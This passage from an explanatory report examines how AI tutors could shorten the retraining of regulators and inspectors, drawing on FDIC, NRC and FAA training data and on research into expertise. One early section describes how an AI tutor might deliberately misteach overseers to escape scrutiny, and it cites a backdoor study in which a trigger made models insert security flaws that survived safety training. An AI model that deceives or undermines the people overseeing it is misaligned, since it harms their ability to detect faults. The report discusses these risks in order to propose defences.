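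The comparison with games has limits. People learn well from AI in games partly because bad ideas quickly lead to losses, and examiners rarely get feedback that fast. Planting faults for them to find can provide only some of that feedback.

### A tutor that misteaches on purpose

The tutor's errors discussed so far are accidental, but they could also be deliberate. A supplier might want overseers to miss certain faults in its products, or an AI system might teach them badly to escape scrutiny. The tutor could do this without obvious lies by teaching everything else well and setting few exercises on the faults it is meant to hide.

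The experiments on inherited error suggest that this could succeed. The researchers deliberately made the AI get certain images wrong, and people kept making those mistakes without it, even though most had noticed that it was sometimes wrong. In the physicians' trial, planted errors also lowered the physicians' accuracy while they had the AI.

Other research shows that this kind of behaviour can stay hidden in a model. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it said 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A tutor trained this way could pass every check an agency ran and still teach errors in lessons about one particular company.

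Neither line of research involved a tutor that decided by itself to mislead its pupils, and the likelihood of that is unknown. An agency can more easily establish the supplier's commercial interest, because it knows who sells the tutor and which companies it regulates. Checking a random sample of lessons would be weak protection, since misleading lessons might be rare. It would be better to test trainees on faults in the supplier's own products, with people outside the company choosing the faults. The agency should also keep a record of every lesson, so that if trainees share a blind spot, it can find out what the tutor taught them and who else needs retraining.

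## How much of a rebuild AI could shorten

Even an honest, effective AI tutor can shorten only the time people spend learning, so how much it speeds up a rebuild depends on how long everything else takes.

### Where the years go

A rebuild has four stages, which can overlap. In recruitment and clearance, the agency finds people and checks that it can trust them with the work. Instruction covers what a class, a manual or a tutor can teach. In supervised practice, trainees do real work while someone experienced watches and corrects them. In the fourth stage, the agency recovers its authority and working routines, so that staff know who decides what and firms accept findings made by people rather than AI systems.

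Official training times suggest that practice usually takes longer than instruction. New examiners at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits and supervises many banks, need about three years to earn a commission, the agency's formal qualification. They must meet a series of benchmarks and pass a technical examination, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2025).

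The FDIC has been losing people who could train new staff. The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Top Management and Performance Challenges* (2026) reports that staff numbers fell by 20% in 2025, from over 6,300 to just over 5,000, and that 17% of the remaining staff could retire in 2026. Under presidential directives, agencies also had to plan on hiring only one person for every four who left. These losses came from government cuts and ordinary departures, not from AI, but they show how a lack of trainers could stall a rebuild before teaching starts.

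The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives its reactor inspectors 24 months to qualify, according to its *Qualification Program for Reactor Inspectors* (2025). Resident inspectors, who work full time at a nuclear plant, can follow a practice-based programme. The NRC's *General Overview of the C-17 Resident Inspector Training and Qualification Program* (2025) allows a few weeks for the first phase and several months for the second. Trainees then become apprentices at a plant, where they do the daily inspections alone while a senior inspector teaches them the harder parts of the job.

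This programme has few compulsory courses. The NRC's *Resident Inspector Technical Proficiency Training and Qualification Journal and Instructions for Completion* (2025) describes it as "highly dependent" on mentors, who teach the trainees and judge whether they can do each task.

Air traffic controllers direct aircraft rather than inspect airlines, but their training is a useful comparison because the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) has broken it down in detail. GAO's *Air Traffic Control Workforce* (2025) reports that people without experience take two to six years to go from application to full certification. They spend only four to six months of that time at the academy, then take more classes and do simulator exercises at the tower or radar centre where they will work, and finally handle live traffic under supervision.

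For some applicants, paperwork takes longer than the academy. Applicants who don't meet the criteria on a first psychological test need a further evaluation, which has recently taken more than two years on average. In August 2024, about 1,200 of the 2,600 candidates in the hiring process were at this step.

### What faster learning would save

Suppose a rebuild normally takes a time *T*, and AI makes a share *f* of it go *s* times as fast. Then

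new total = *T*(1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

The rebuild can never take less than *T*(1 − *f*), however good the AI is, because that is the time it doesn't affect.

A hypothetical rebuild takes 60 months, with 12 for recruitment and clearance, 12 for instruction and 36 for supervised practice, during which the agency recovers its routines. Instruction is a fifth of the total, so *f* is 0.2. If AI shortened instruction in the same ratio as the Navy's Digital Tutor, from 35 weeks to 16, *s* would be about 2.2 and the rebuild would take 53.5 months. The table also shows what happens if AI shortens the practice.

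| What AI shortens | Recruitment | Instruction | Practice | Total | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 12 | 36 | 60 | None |
| Instruction only | 12 | 5.5 | 36 | 53.5 | 6.5 months (11%) |
| Instruction, and practice by a third | 12 | 5.5 | 24 | 41.5 | 18.5 months (31%) |
| Instruction, and practice to six months | 12 | 5.5 | 6 | 23.5 | 36.5 months (61%) |

A tutor as fast as the Navy's would therefore save only about half a year if it replaced just classes. Better administration could save almost as much. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which employs the controllers, now processes applicants continuously instead of in large batches. Its report *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026* states that the new hiring process is more than four months shorter in some cases.

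The large saving in the last row requires tutoring to replace five sixths of the practice. The nearest support for this is the claim made for the Air Force's Sherlock tutor, which covered only rare, difficult faults in one kind of equipment. Duke Energy provides a more ordinary example. It used to take 15 to 24 months to train a reactor operator. According to *Innovative Approach to the Nuclear Initial License Operator Training*, from the nuclear industry's trade body, NEI, the company redesigned the course and cut it to 12 months. That is a saving of between a fifth and a half, for people who operate reactors rather than inspect them.

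Retraining former practitioners could save more time than giving novices an AI tutor. If the agency still employs its old examiners, it can skip recruitment. At the 40% savings used earlier for a returning examiner, they would need about 29 months of instruction and practice instead of 48, without help from AI. Novices with a tutor that speeds up only instruction would need 53.5 months in all.

Agencies already give credit for experience. The NRC tells supervisors to accept earlier work and training as evidence of skill whenever possible. The FAA lets experienced controllers skip the academy, but only if they have done the job within the past five years. That limit is a rough official guess at how long the skill lasts.

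The formula describes one group of learners going through the stages together, but an agency may not have enough mentors to train everyone at once. The FAA calls training capacity the main constraint on its workforce growth. Officials told GAO that facilities short of controllers may be reluctant to release experienced ones to teach at the academy.

Suppose an agency needs 20 inspectors and has five mentors, each of whom can take two trainees through a two-year apprenticeship. Training all 20 takes four years because they must go through in two groups. If practice on simulated cases lets each mentor supervise four trainees, the agency can train all 20 at once and finish in two years, even though no one learns faster. AI may be more likely to achieve this than a sixfold cut in the practice each trainee needs, since the mentors stay in place and have less routine teaching to do.

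The agency would also have to start with more than 20 trainees to end up with 20 inspectors. Of the inexperienced recruits who applied between 2017 and 2022 and began at the FAA's academy, about 43% were no longer controllers or in training by 2024. At that rate, the agency would need at least 35 trainees. A tutor that helped struggling trainees finish would lower that number, though some trainees leave for reasons a tutor can't change, such as a posting far from family and friends.

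### When practice builds sound judgement

The case for replacing real practice depends on how much people learn from it. In their 2009 paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to settle when a professional's intuition deserves trust. They expected to disagree, because Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that expert intuition is often wrong, while Klein had studied firefighters and others whose quick judgements were often excellent.

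They agreed on two conditions. First, the work must contain regular patterns, so that observable cues reliably indicate what is true or what will happen next. Second, people must be able to learn these patterns through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. The patterns can be statistical, as in poker, where good players lose many hands but do better than weak players over time.

Their example of sound intuition is nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. The nurses saw many babies and soon learned from the course of the illness whether they had been right. At first they couldn't explain their judgements, but when interviewers asked about particular cases, the nurses described the signs they had noticed, including some missing from the medical literature. Researchers then used these signs to create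 a training programme for new nurses.

Experience can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, didn't wash his hands, and so infected the patients he suspected. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls settings with such misleading feedback "wicked" environments.

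Inspection can be wicked in a milder way. An inspector who distrusts family-owned firms will search them more thoroughly, find more faults and feel that she was right. She will find fewer faults at the firms she trusts because she spends less time there. After ten years, she may be very confident but no better at choosing which firms to search. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence is a poor guide to skill because people cannot tell where their intuitions come from.

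A professional can be skilled in one part of her job and have little skill in another. In a 1992 review, James Shanteau found good expert performance among accountants, grain inspectors and insurance analysts, but poor performance among court judges and intelligence analysts. Auditors appeared on both lists. Kahneman and Klein suggest that auditors may be good at judging figures such as the money customers owe a company, but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Their source was a private message from Shanteau, so the example is plausible but untested.

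These findings suggest that the 36 months of practice in the example may not all be necessary. If a trainee gets no reliable feedback on whether a manager was lying, three years of interviews may increase her confidence more than her accuracy. A few weeks of realistic simulated interviews with known answers could teach her more. Where real work gives good feedback, as with checking figures, a simulator has to save time by offering more cases per week.

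### Four oversight tasks compared

Applying the two conditions to particular jobs involves some guesswork, but it helps to show where simulated practice has the most to offer.

| Task | Regular patterns | Feedback from real work | What simulated cases could add | What remains disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | Strong, as the same kinds of error recur | Tests can expose errors in minutes, but security flaws may stay hidden for years | Programs with planted security flaws | Whether a risk is small enough to accept |
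| Accident investigation | Strong for physical causes, weaker for human ones | Laboratory tests may show what broke, but accidents are rare | Many accidents with known causes | How much responsibility lies with management |
| Bank examination | Strong in calculations, weak in forecasts of crises | Wrong figures show up quickly, but a weak bank can survive for years | Altered risk models and managers with something to hide | How much capital is enough for an unfamiliar crisis |
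| Investigative reporting | Fairly strong in financial records, weak in sources' motives | People may dispute a published story, but missed stories rarely come to light | Sets of documents that conceal an invented scheme | Whether publication is fair and in the public interest |

Code review seems the best candidate for using AI to retrain people. AI can produce large numbers of flawed programs, and running an attack can confirm that a flaw is real, so trainees don't have to rely on the tutor's judgment. In accident investigation, simulation would help mainly by supplying examples of rare accidents, but trainees would still need to handle real wreckage and interview frightened witnesses.

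Bank examination is a more mixed case. A simulator can immediately show trainees that a risk model left out a group of loans or that a simulated manager was hiding a loss. But if all the simulated liars answer a little too smoothly, trainees will learn to distrust smooth answers, and the simulator will itself be a wicked environment. An agency should therefore check whether trainees who do well in the simulator also do better on old cases with known outcomes.

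Investigative reporters would probably gain the least. A simulator could help them practise tracing payments through company records, but their hardest decisions are often about whether a source is reliable enough or whether a story justifies the harm it may do, and experienced editors disagree about these. A tutor that marked one answer as correct would give quick but inaccurate feedback, and the reporter might gain more confidence than skill. She would learn more from seeing several editors' reasons and arguing with them.

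Some skills may not be worth rebuilding. Kahneman and Klein recommend using statistical formulas instead of human judgement to predict which personal loans will default, because the signs are weak and people weigh them inconsistently. A bank regulator could reasonably leave these predictions to software. It would still need people who can tell when the economy has changed too much for the formula to work, and Kahneman and Klein warn that people become less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge.

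### How agencies use simulation now

Trainee nuclear inspectors already practice partly on invented cases. They learn to take safety complaints by having a mentor play the person complaining. For the final assessment, the NRC gives candidates simulated problems 30 to 45 days in advance, and a board of at least three people then questions them for two to three hours. An AI tutor could supply many more invented complaints and violations. But trainees must also find their way around real plants and deal with the staff there, and only a visit can teach them what a particular control room normally looks like.

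Trainees in the NRC's programme could also qualify sooner if they learned faster, because they ask to be assessed on each task when they feel ready and move on once they pass. Agencies that require a fixed period of service would first have to change their rules. Under a two-year requirement, for example, a trainee who mastered the work in one year would still have to wait another year to qualify.

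The FAA is using tower simulators at 117 facilities and expects them to shorten certification, though this is not yet a measured result. Trainees can repeat a difficult situation in a simulator as often as they like, which they can't do with live traffic. The FAA's plan describes AI mainly as a way to predict and balance air traffic, not as a tutor. The NRC has introduced an AI tool called SimplifAI, which helps staff find information and produce documents, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *The Inspector General’s Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (2025). As described, it is closer to an assistant that gives answers than to a tutor.

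### Getting the agency working again

An agency needs more than trained people to be capable. The FDIC had experienced staff when three large American banks failed in the spring of 2023, but it also had problems that more skilled examiners would not have fixed. The FDIC Office of Inspector General found that the agency had never assessed its overall readiness for such failures, and that its divisions had not coordinated well enough to make sure their systems could handle a large bank.

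Teaching can also disrupt the agency's other work. In a separate review, the FDIC's inspectors general found that 53 of 71 examinations of companies that provide services to banks were late, largely because the agency had assigned its limited staff to legally required bank examinations. An agency that takes its best inspectors off cases to mentor trainees must also choose which work to delay, and may have to accept a longer backlog for a year or two.

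An agency can restore its old routines more easily if it has kept them. The FDIC abandoned a new purchasing system, which had cost nearly $10 million, within five months of introducing it. It could go back to its earlier systems and some manual reporting because they were still there. An inspectorate that relies on AI should keep its old forms, its direct access to firms' data and its rules on who signs off a case, and use them occasionally to make sure they work.

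If restoring routines took another 12 months after the practice ended, the rebuild in the example would take 72 months instead of 60. Even on the most optimistic estimate, the tutor would then cut the total by about half, rather than by 61%. Firms may also challenge the first findings that newly trained inspectors make alone, and only a record of sound decisions is likely to persuade them to stop.

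### When the work changes during the rebuild

A rebuild also has to prepare people for the work they will do when they finish training. In May 2025 a presidential order gave the NRC 18 months to issue revised rules. A trainee who started that month and took the full 24 months to qualify would finish six months after the deadline. The NRC Office of the Inspector General also describes plans to restart three permanently shut-down plants, and new small reactors that the existing rules don't fit well.

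Overseers of AI face much faster change. A five-year programme to train AI auditors that began in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT appeared, would finish in December 2026, when AI agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Much of its original syllabus would be useless by then.

A short rebuild is more valuable when the knowledge examiners need keeps changing. If a tenth of it goes out of date each year, about 41% of what they learned at the start will be obsolete after five years, but only about 19% after two. A tutor that shortened the rebuild from 60 months to 23.5 would therefore also spare the agency much of the reteaching.

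But fast change also makes the tutor harder to build. Simulated cases need known answers, and nobody yet knows how a new financial product or a new kind of AI system will fail. Designers can plant faults they imagine, but trainees may then learn to look only for those. Kahneman and Klein consider it a mark of real expertise to recognise when a case fits no familiar pattern, so some practice cases should contain problems the lessons have not covered.

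Trainees would also need regular contact with current work. In the most optimistic version of the example, they get only six months of real practice. An agency would do better to spread those months across the whole training period than to leave them until the end, after the instruction and simulated cases. Trainees could then compare the simulator with the firms they visit and report what has changed while the agency still has time to correct the lessons.
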